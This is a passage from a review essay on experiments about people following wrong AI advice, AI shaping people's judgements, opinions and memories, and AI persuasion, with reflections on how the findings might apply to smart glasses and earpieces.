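An experiment that compared a headset with a phone would need to be much larger than any of these. Suppose people follow 39% of wrong instructions on a headset, as in Rejc's experiment, and 25% on a phone. Researchers would need about 170 planted errors on each device to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With three errors per person, each group would need at least 57 people, and probably more, because someone who follows one wrong instruction is more likely to follow the next.

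## Experiments on following AI advice when it is wrong

Researchers have tested the effects of wrong AI advice far more often on people at desks than on people wearing headsets. In most of these experiments, participants make a series of judgements to which the researchers know the right answers, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Either participants get advice on only some judgements, or one group gets advice while another works alone. The researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong and don't tell participants which.

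Researchers can measure the harm from wrong AI advice and the benefit from correct advice by comparing people's accuracy in each case with their accuracy without advice. Some of the best-known experiments have no such baseline, so their results mix harm and benefit.

### From cockpits to clinics

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues did the early work on automation bias in the 1990s, with pilots in flight simulators and volunteers in laboratories. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, they thought people with automated cues search less for information and make less use of what they already have.

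Other fields, especially medicine, soon took up the idea. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched 13,821 papers and reviewed the 74 that met their criteria. They pooled four studies of computer advice to clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. This increase is relative, so clinicians who would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases working alone would make about 25 with wrong advice. In one study in the review, clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases, close to the 7% that Rosbach and colleagues later found among pathologists.

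These effects are modest and come from only four studies, but wrong advice can have serious consequences in practice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received drugs they didn't need.

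Later work on prescribing software measured both kinds of automation bias error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants missed prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert, and acted on alerts that were wrong. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people spent a smaller share of their time viewing the information they needed for checking when they had the software's help. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors.

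### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

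The last column of this table estimates overall accuracy on those 40 mammograms, 70% of which had a correct suggestion.

| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Overall, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

In the first row, inexperienced radiologists were 60 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Wrong advice may account for only part of that gap, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and nobody knows how the radiologists would have done alone. If they would have rated 60% correctly, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

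The table also shows underreliance. When the radiologists overruled the AI, it was often right. A wrong rating on a case where the AI was right meant the radiologist had rejected its suggestion, so all three groups rejected nearly one in five correct suggestions. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, more than either of the two less experienced groups.

Wrong automated diagnoses also reduced doctors' accuracy in an experiment with ECGs by Bond and colleagues. Accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among 15 doctors training in cardiology, and from 86% to 27% among 15 other doctors, according to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies.

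Doctors trained in AI still seem prone to following its advice when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which physicians with AI training made diagnoses using a current language model that gave some wrong advice. The physicians showed significant automation bias.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

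*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026), reports three experiments on cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. The research included a baseline. Participants answered seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

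In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each puzzle. They could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half the puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the chatbot available, accuracy was 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The benefit was therefore about 25 points and the harm about 14. (Shaw and Nave also write that correct answers were "over 16 times greater" when the AI was right, using data from all three experiments. That is a ratio of odds. In the first experiment, people were right a little more than twice as often.)

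Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did and it gave the wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This rate overstates overreliance because many people would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people opened it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So out of every 80 wrong answers that people followed, the chatbot probably caused about 27 of the mistakes.

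The experiment doesn't show whether this amounts to surrender, because it measured which answers people gave, not how closely they examined the chatbot's. Some people may have read the explanation, found that it matched their own first guess and sensibly felt more certain. Repeating the experiment with wrong answers that nobody would think of alone would help settle the question. If people still followed four out of five, they would clearly be replacing their own judgement with the AI's.

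More worryingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers. As with the wearers who chose coffee machines in the X-ray view, people couldn't rely on their own sense of how they were doing to detect mistakes.

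### Errors hidden in longer answers

A puzzle has one answer, which a person either follows or doesn't. A longer answer from a chatbot may contain a dozen claims, and the user can keep some and change others. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tested this with 77 people, using a chatbot built on GPT-4. (The lead author, Chang Liu, shares a surname with the first authors of the VisionClaw and coffee machine papers.) The researchers planted errors in its answers to three kinds of task:

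- ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, where the chatbot gave a wrong order and invented reasons for it
- summarising a 700-word scientific article, where it changed 11 facts, for example by claiming that sneezing flushes out cells instead of particles
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, where it included 20 false details such as wrong admission prices.

Participants had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine. If they challenged an error, the chatbot defended it. A browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers measured overreliance by counting the planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking task, they measured how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

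The researchers then used software to group similar stretches of behaviour and looked for groups whose members had unusually high or low overreliance. In the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, usually in whole paragraphs, and rarely edited it. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times and often revised the text. In the ranking task, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot before placing each item, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. People with low overreliance also tended to read the task carefully first.

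Some of this is nearly circular, because people who paste more text also paste more of the planted errors, and keep them unless they edit them out. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot and warned them that they might lose some of their pay if they didn't take the experiment seriously, so some of the pasting may just have been people following instructions within a tight time limit. The researchers say that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour.

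Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, apparently in doubt, and then typed follow-up questions to the chatbot. This behaviour appeared only in groups with high overreliance. One participant reported having disagreed with the chatbot and discussed the reasons, "and it convinced me". These people noticed a possible problem, which many participants in such experiments don't, but they raised it with the same chatbot that had made the error, and it gave them a plausible answer.

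### What makes people more or less likely to follow

Experience seemed to help in several of these experiments. In the mammography results, very experienced radiologists accepted correct suggestions about as often as inexperienced ones did but rejected many more of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Romeo and Conti describe a similar finding by Kücking and colleagues, who tested 210 nurses and physicians on wound assessment. Those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI recommendations.

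Experts don't always have this advantage, though. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. AI improved performance about equally for experts and non-experts in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. The reviewers think expertise mainly affects how readily people accept advice. Experts tend to accept less of it, which protects them when the AI is wrong but hurts their performance when they are wrong and the AI is right.

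Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians who were unsure of their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's. This is reasonable if the unsure clinicians are also wrong more often. In Bond's ECG experiment, however, confidence predicted accuracy only among the cardiology trainees. Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows that confidence reported after using an AI is even less informative about accuracy.

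In Shaw and Nave's work, trust in AI was the personal factor most consistently linked to relying on the chatbot. In their first two experiments, people who trusted AI more used the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test resisted wrong answers better in the first experiment, but in the second, scores did not predict who followed the chatbot.

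Studies seem to disagree about whether time pressure makes people follow AI advice more. Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and another 257 as long as they liked. Without a chatbot's help, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%). By contrast, in work reviewed by Romeo and Conti, Cao and colleagues found that people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time for their final decision.

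The way the advice arrived may explain the difference. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat and ask a question within the time limit, so getting advice used up time. Some who opened the chat probably ran out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. In Cao's experiment, the suggestion appeared automatically, and only considering it took time. The type of task also matters, since Cao's participants resisted the AI more on spatial reasoning problems, even when they were in a hurry.

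Researchers have also disagreed about workload. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) concluded that total mental load, including the work of checking the machine, seems to matter more than the number of tasks, because people with only one task can show automation bias too. But in the prescribing experiment described above, the researchers were surprised to find that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected automation bias errors.

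Difficult tasks may increase reliance mainly because people need more help with them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports experiments in which participants sorted shapes with an automated aid. They sought its help more on difficult trials and were more strongly influenced by it, including when it was unreliable. But some difficult tasks are easy to check, such as a crossword clue once someone suggests the word, and some easy tasks are tedious to check. Experiments that vary only the difficulty of the task may therefore miss the difficulty of checking, which Lyell and Coiera consider important.

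As in the cueing experiments, people watch a system less closely when it has usually been right. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are also more likely to miss its errors at the end of a shift. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions, so their radiologists may have followed the wrong ones more than if an early suggestion had been poor.

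Telling people they are responsible for the outcome may help less than expected. Goddard and colleagues list an emphasis on accountability among the things that reduce automation bias. But in *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job candidates with an AI dashboard, participants who were told they were responsible checked the AI's recommendations no more thoroughly than the control group.

### When people reject good advice

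Some researchers have found the opposite problem, which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named algorithm aversion in 2015. In some of their experiments, participants could bet on their own forecasts of how well business students would do or on a statistical model's forecasts. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

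Researchers may find both aversion and overreliance because they ask people different questions. Dietvorst's participants saw how the forecasts turned out and then chose between the model and a person for a series of forecasts. Dratsch's radiologists considered one suggestion at a time and never made that choice. A person could decide against using an algorithm in general and still defer to it on a particular case.

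People's opinions of an algorithm can also differ from what they do with its advice. Gaube and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti discuss, gave radiologists and other physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality but relied on it anyway. Both groups tended to follow advice from either source.

It is unclear how much automation bias depends on the advice coming from a machine. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on decisions about teachers' jobs. Participants saw a numeric prediction about each teacher from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, and in one, with civil servants, they followed it less. Participants were more likely to act on a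 low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Romeo and Conti cite two more studies in which researchers found no automation bias and considered confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing views, more important.

In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, by contrast, advice labelled as AI had a larger effect than advice labelled as expert. So the label sometimes matters, but people also follow plenty of wrong advice from other people. An experiment without a human adviser for comparison can show that wrong advice does harm, but not that AI advice affects people differently from human advice.

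A good system can fail to help if people reject its good advice. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies of AI in hospitals in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, so patients did no better. They also cite a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnoses, even though the chatbot alone did better than the physicians.

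Romeo and Conti's review probably understates this problem. They searched for studies that used terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", and excluded studies of trust that didn't address automation bias. Researchers who found only aversion to AI advice would be unlikely to use those terms. The 35 studies in the review are therefore useful for learning when people follow wrong advice, but not for judging whether people accept too much or too little advice overall.

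### Harm from wrong advice and the effect overall

An AI can do harm every time it is wrong and still make people more accurate on the whole. If it is right on a share p of cases, the overall change in accuracy is

p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm.

Access to an AI leaves average accuracy unchanged when the share of its answers that are correct equals harm ÷ (benefit + harm), where benefit is the gain in accuracy when the AI is right and harm is the loss when it is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the benefit was 25.2 points and the harm was 14.3, so the break-even share was 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%. The chatbot was right only about half the time, but people were so often wrong on their own that having it available raised their average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%.

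Their third experiment shows how much this depends on the participants. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The others got neither the rewards nor the feedback. Everyone had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which served as the baseline.

| Experiment | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | How often the chatbot must be right to help |
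|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Shaw and Nave stress that people given rewards and feedback overruled the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without them. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, which is the reverse of algorithm aversion, even though the feedback exposed many of the chatbot's mistakes.

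The result looks less encouraging next to people's accuracy without the chatbot. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points when people worked alone, but by only 15 when the chatbot was wrong. The chatbot's wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points, up from about 12, because people who tried harder had more correct answers of their own to lose. Overall, the chatbot no longer helped them, since they got 63.3% right with it and 64.2% without. These comparisons are rough because each person answered only one puzzle alone, but they show why people overruling the chatbot more often doesn't prove that its wrong answers do less harm.

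The broadest evidence on overall effects is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to fall short of the better one in tasks that involved making a decision, and to do better in tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI alone, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it.

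The two parts of that result matter for different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI would compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, and might reasonably adopt it. Someone deciding whether doctors should be able to overrule the AI would ask whether their changes improve on its advice, and they may not. An average also doesn't show which patients are affected by the errors. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, but that doesn't help a patient whose doctor acts on a wrong alert.

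### From the screen to glasses and earpieces

The mammography experiment may be the best guide to how people will use labels shown in AI glasses, because the radiologists saw the evidence and the AI's suggestion together. Seeing the mammogram didn't help them much if they lacked the skill to interpret it. Someone looking at a mushroom through glasses that label it edible is in a similar position, and most people know less about mushrooms than an inexperienced radiologist knows about mammograms. Expertise will probably matter for wearers too, and they will probably often feel surer than they should.

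Other results depend on letting people choose whether to get advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and its errors hardly affected them. Glasses that offer information unprompted would reach these people too, though they might ignore it. Experiments with optional chatbots could therefore underestimate how many people a proactive assistant would influence.

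The largest difference between these experiments and cycling with an earpiece is how much time people have. A cyclist may have two seconds to act on a spoken direction, whereas Shaw and Nave's shortest limit was 30 seconds and participants in the misinformation experiment had 15 minutes per task. Shaw and Nave found that time pressure didn't make people follow the AI more, but their participants had to spend time asking for its advice. Cao's study is more like using an earpiece, because the suggestion appeared without people asking for it and they had little time to consider it. Under those conditions, people did stay closer to the AI's suggestion.

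The error rates in these experiments were also higher than people would accept in glasses they use every day. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles. With a better assistant, wearers would meet fewer errors but would probably be less alert to each one, so the experiments could underestimate the harm per error in everyday use. They could also overestimate it, because participants had little to lose by being wrong, whereas a wearer who might miss a train has more reason to check the advice.

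Most of the warning signs of overreliance in the misinformation experiment don't apply to wearable assistants. Wearers don't copy and paste, so designers would need other signals, such as whether the wearer looked at the object before acting. A wearer can still hesitate and then ask the assistant again, as nine people did in the ranking task, but asking again would be a poor check if the assistant defends its mistakes.

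## Experiments on whether AI output changes people's own judgement

A person can follow a wrong answer from an AI without changing how they judge things themselves. Someone whose AI glasses label a poisonous mushroom as edible may pick it, then take the glasses off and judge mushrooms as before. Or they may get the wrong idea from the label of what an edible mushroom looks like, and repeat the mistake without the glasses. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to test what people judge, believe or remember without the AI's answer in front of them, preferably after switching the AI off and again some weeks later.

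### A small bias that grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the most detailed experiments on this question, with 1,401 participants in all. In the first experiment, participants saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Each face was a blend of a sad and a happy expression, and exactly half of the arrays were more sad.

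Fifty people who did this alone answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers used these 5,000 answers to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The network then classified 65% of 300 new arrays as "more sad".

The bias grew because the answers were noisy. People had classified only 63% of the arrays correctly. When a network can't find a reliable pattern in its examples, it can still match more of them by choosing the more common answer more often. If the answers were random except that 53% were "more sad", a network that always answered "more sad" would match 53% of them, and no other strategy would do better. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on answers like these, it classified every array as "more sad". When they used accurate answers with the same three-point bias, the network's bias stayed at three points.

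A new group of 50 people then judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 33% of the arrays where the network disagreed, which shows only that they followed advice. Their first answers are better evidence of a change in their own judgement, because they gave these before seeing the network's answer to that array. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61% in the last, about three-quarters of the way from the group's original 49.9% to the network's 65%.

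Glickman and Sharot also tested whether this depended on the partner being a machine. Some participants saw answers from other people instead, and the researchers misled two groups about whether their partner was a person or a machine.

| Source of the answers | Label | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed | "More sad" first answers, first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
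| AI | Human | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 11% | No significant rise (average 51.5%) |

People who thought they were seeing an AI's answers changed their own about a third of the time, whether the answers really came from an AI or from other people. But their first answers ended up seven points further towards "more sad" when the answers they saw came from the AI than when they came from people. The human answers were less biased and probably noisier, so people had less of a pattern to learn. How often people accept advice is therefore a poor measure of how much it changes their own judgement.

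The faces may not have looked any sadder to these participants. They could earn a bonus for good performance, so someone who believed the network was better at the task might have decided to answer "more sad" whenever they were unsure. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that learning from an apparently superior judge can be rational. Someone who learned that the network was biased could easily drop a deliberate strategy, but might find it harder to undo a change in perception. The researchers never switched the network off in this experiment, and they say it is still unknown how long the effect lasts.

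### What accurate and inaccurate algorithms teach

In another experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always right. Another gave estimates about 25 points too high on average. The third made errors as large as the second's, but in both directions.

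To stop people from copying the algorithm, Glickman and Sharot revealed its estimate only after participants had given their own and decided how much weight each should have in a joint answer. Working with the biased algorithm raised people's average rightward error from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The algorithm with scattered errors caused no significant bias. With the accurate algorithm, the average size of people's errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

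These changes were small but grew with practice. When 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, their bias reached about 5 points, while another 50 who worked only with the accurate one reduced their error by about 3.6. An answer that appears after someone has made their own attempt works like a teacher's correction. People learned from it whether it was right or wrong, so the same arrangement could improve or worsen their judgement.

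Participants also misjudged how much each algorithm had influenced them. They said the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equally large effects. They thought the biased algorithm had influenced them no more than the one with scattered errors.

Glickman and Sharot wrote these algorithms for the experiment, so they also tested Stable Diffusion, a program that people use to generate pictures from written descriptions. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants looked at six real faces, of men and women from three ethnic groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed sets of three generated pictures for 1.5 seconds each and repeated the task. They chose a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards.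 A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

This is a stricter test than the experiments with faces or dots, because the AI's output was gone when people made their final choices. But its purpose was also the easiest of the three for participants to guess. They knew that an AI had made the pictures and that the pictures showed financial managers, and then they answered the same question about financial managers again. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected and gone along with it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Others may have taken the pictures as information about who does the job.

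### Mistakes that outlasted the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, centred their experiments on removing the AI. Participants acted as doctors diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of them, samples with mostly dark cells were positive and samples with mostly light cells were negative. The rule was reversed for the other half. The task was easy enough that people working alone rarely made mistakes.

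A fictitious AI labelled each of 60 samples "positive" or "negative". It mislabelled all ten samples in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light, and labelled the other 50 correctly. In the second experiment, 100 people worked with these labels and 99 without. The people with labels misclassified 35% of the samples with this mix, compared with 6% for the others. Both groups then classified 25 more samples without labels. The group that had used the AI still misclassified 18% of the samples with this mix, compared with 5% for the other group.

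A third experiment, with 197 people, produced an even more lasting effect. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the problem samples while they had it and 33% after it was gone. The rest started alone and misclassified 7%, then 37% once the AI's labels appeared. Practising alone first didn't protect people, although the researchers had hoped it would.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who have relied on the AI's labels may need time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The second explanation seems more likely because of how people judged samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its bias for 2.9 of 5 such samples on average, compared with 2.2 for the others. Carelessness alone would not obviously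 push people in that direction. They may have reasoned that an AI that was usually right understood the borderline cases better than they did.

Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. At the end of the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in its recommendations.

The paper describes the influence as long-term, but people classified the unassisted samples in the same session as the assisted ones. A demand effect is less of a worry than with the pictures of managers, because the instructions gave a clear rule and following the AI meant breaking it. The bias was unusually regular. Real diagnostic software also makes systematic errors, but doctors can correct them using training, colleagues and later test results, which these participants didn't have.

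### Opinions that moved while people wrote

Many of the questions people might discuss with an assistant have no right answer, unlike the question of what a tissue sample shows, so an AI could change what people think about them without making a factual mistake. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this with 2,582 people in two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote short essays in an application that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it up to favour one side.

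Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal. When the participant typed "In my view", the software suggested finishing the sentence with an argument that the penalty violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had no help, some had suggestions in favour of testing from GPT-3.5, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided. In a survey afterwards, people who had written with the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who had no help.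 The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't fully explain the change.

About 30% of the people given suggestions never accepted one. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among them. Williams-Ceci told Dolan, more cautiously, that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could mean only that the average for the whole group moved. The difference matters because people who reject every pro-testing suggestion may have disliked testing from the start, so comparing them with the whole control group would not be fair.

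The second experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. Their opinions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group's did not.

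About three-quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. This makes a simple demand effect less likely, since people who see nothing odd about the assistant have little reason to guess that the study is about its bias. The survey also included questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

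People may still have wanted to agree with the essay they had just written. Williams-Ceci mentions several possible mechanisms, including that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or that the arguments on one side come to mind more easily. Both effects could fade within a day. The early baseline shows what people thought at the start, but the researchers measured only short-term change, so how long the change lasted is unknown.

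*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already reported similar results. In that study, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and a one-sided assistant affected both their posts and their answers to a later survey. In both projects, though, the researchers chose the assistant's opinion. Commercial writing tools can also have political leanings, but these may be weaker and may vary by topic. The experiments show what a consistent bias could do, but they don't measure how much bias people encounter in everyday writing such as email.

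### Why a warning worked in one case and not the other

Neither of the warnings that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested reduced the shift, though they had expected warnings to help. They told some people before they wrote that the suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately afterwards. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

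Warnings looked more useful a month later, when Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their tissue experiments with different instructions in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In one experiment, they told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In another, half of the participants read only a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples on which the AI was always wrong. The figures for the general warning average two groups of about equal size.

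| Experiment and instructions | With the AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment, no warning | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, third experiment, no warning | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2026, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 2026, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2026, no general warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2026, general warning | 17% | about 14% |

The general warning roughly halved the errors, both with the AI and without it. In the experiment with percentages, the differences between the groups after the AI was off could have been due to chance. Neither kind of warning clearly changed how people classified the samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In a further experiment with 243 people, those who had read the warning and then used the AI still made more errors than a group that never used the AI.

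Participants who weren't told the AI's error rate guessed it was 22%, fairly close to the true 17% and closer than either of the other groups guessed, but they followed its mistakes most often. Knowing how often the AI was wrong therefore doesn't seem to be what protected people. The warning may have worked by making them look at the cells instead of the label.

That would also explain why warnings failed with the essays. Someone who distrusts a label on a tissue sample can check it by counting cells, but there is no comparable check for an argument about the death penalty. Readers can discount the argument, but they can't easily tell how much reading it has already changed their view. The warning in the tissue task also reduced errors while the AI was on, so people had fewer mistakes to carry over.

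Awareness of an AI's bias can reduce its influence even on opinions when the AI is openly trying to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. People in an argument expect the other side to try to change their minds and can argue back, whereas an autocomplete suggestion looks like help with their own sentence.

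### False memories

An AI might also change what people remember having seen. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images and then gave them an unrelated task. Each participant then saw one of four sets: the same images, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. The edits added, removed or changed people, objects or surroundings, for example by increasing the military presence in a scene or removing visible effects of climate change.

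Participants who saw videos of edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as those who saw the originals twice. They were also 1.19 times as confident in their false memories. When the edits concerned people, 45% of the memories this group reported were false.

Some of these answers may be reasonable inferences. A participant who forgot whether there were soldiers in the first picture, and who took the second to be a faithful copy, might use the second to fill the gap. In everyday life, someone who formed a false belief this way can still mislead others. But the claim that people made such inferences is weaker than the claim that the AI overwrote their memories. The participants were also remembering pictures of other people's lives, and did so after a short task instead of months later. They might better remember a scene they had been part of.

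These edits are more realistic than the errors in the tissue task. Phone software already removes passers-by and combines the best parts of several shots, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues worry that a witness who later studies such a photograph of a crime scene could misremember it. Photographs taken with smart glasses could distort someone's memory of an ordinary afternoon in the same way. A headset that removed a passer-by from the live view would create a different problem, because the wearer would never have seen the person and so would have no accurate memory to distort.

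Conversation can have a similar effect. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that chatbots interviewing witnesses increased false memories. However, machines may not influence memory more than people do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a social robot gave people false information before a memory test. People adopted 77% of the false words as their own errors, but the robot's influence was comparable to a human's.

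### Persuasion at the speed of speech

Rosenberg worries that wearables could be used to persuade people deliberately, and recent text chatbots are very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, studied 18,978 text conversations. They found that AI moved people's political attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, and raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers.

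Much of that advantage may not carry over to an assistant in an earpiece. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An assistant that speaks aloud has to talk at roughly human pace, and one that whispers a few words during a conversation has even less room for argument. It could still match a skilled human persuader, though, and be available all day.

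### What could carry over to glasses and earpieces

Glickman and Sharot, Vicente and Matute, Williams-Ceci and colleagues, and Hackenburg and colleagues all presented the AI's output on ordinary screens rather than through glasses, a headset or an earpiece, so any conclusion about people who wear such devices is an extrapolation.

The tissue experiments are probably the closest to labels shown in a lens, because people saw the label and the evidence together, as they did in the mammography experiment. If wearers learn in the same way, they should learn more from consistent errors than from random ones, as people did with the dots. Glasses that always mistake one species of mushroom for another could teach the wearer a false rule, which random mistakes might not do. Accurate labels could teach people to recognise birds or trees for themselves.

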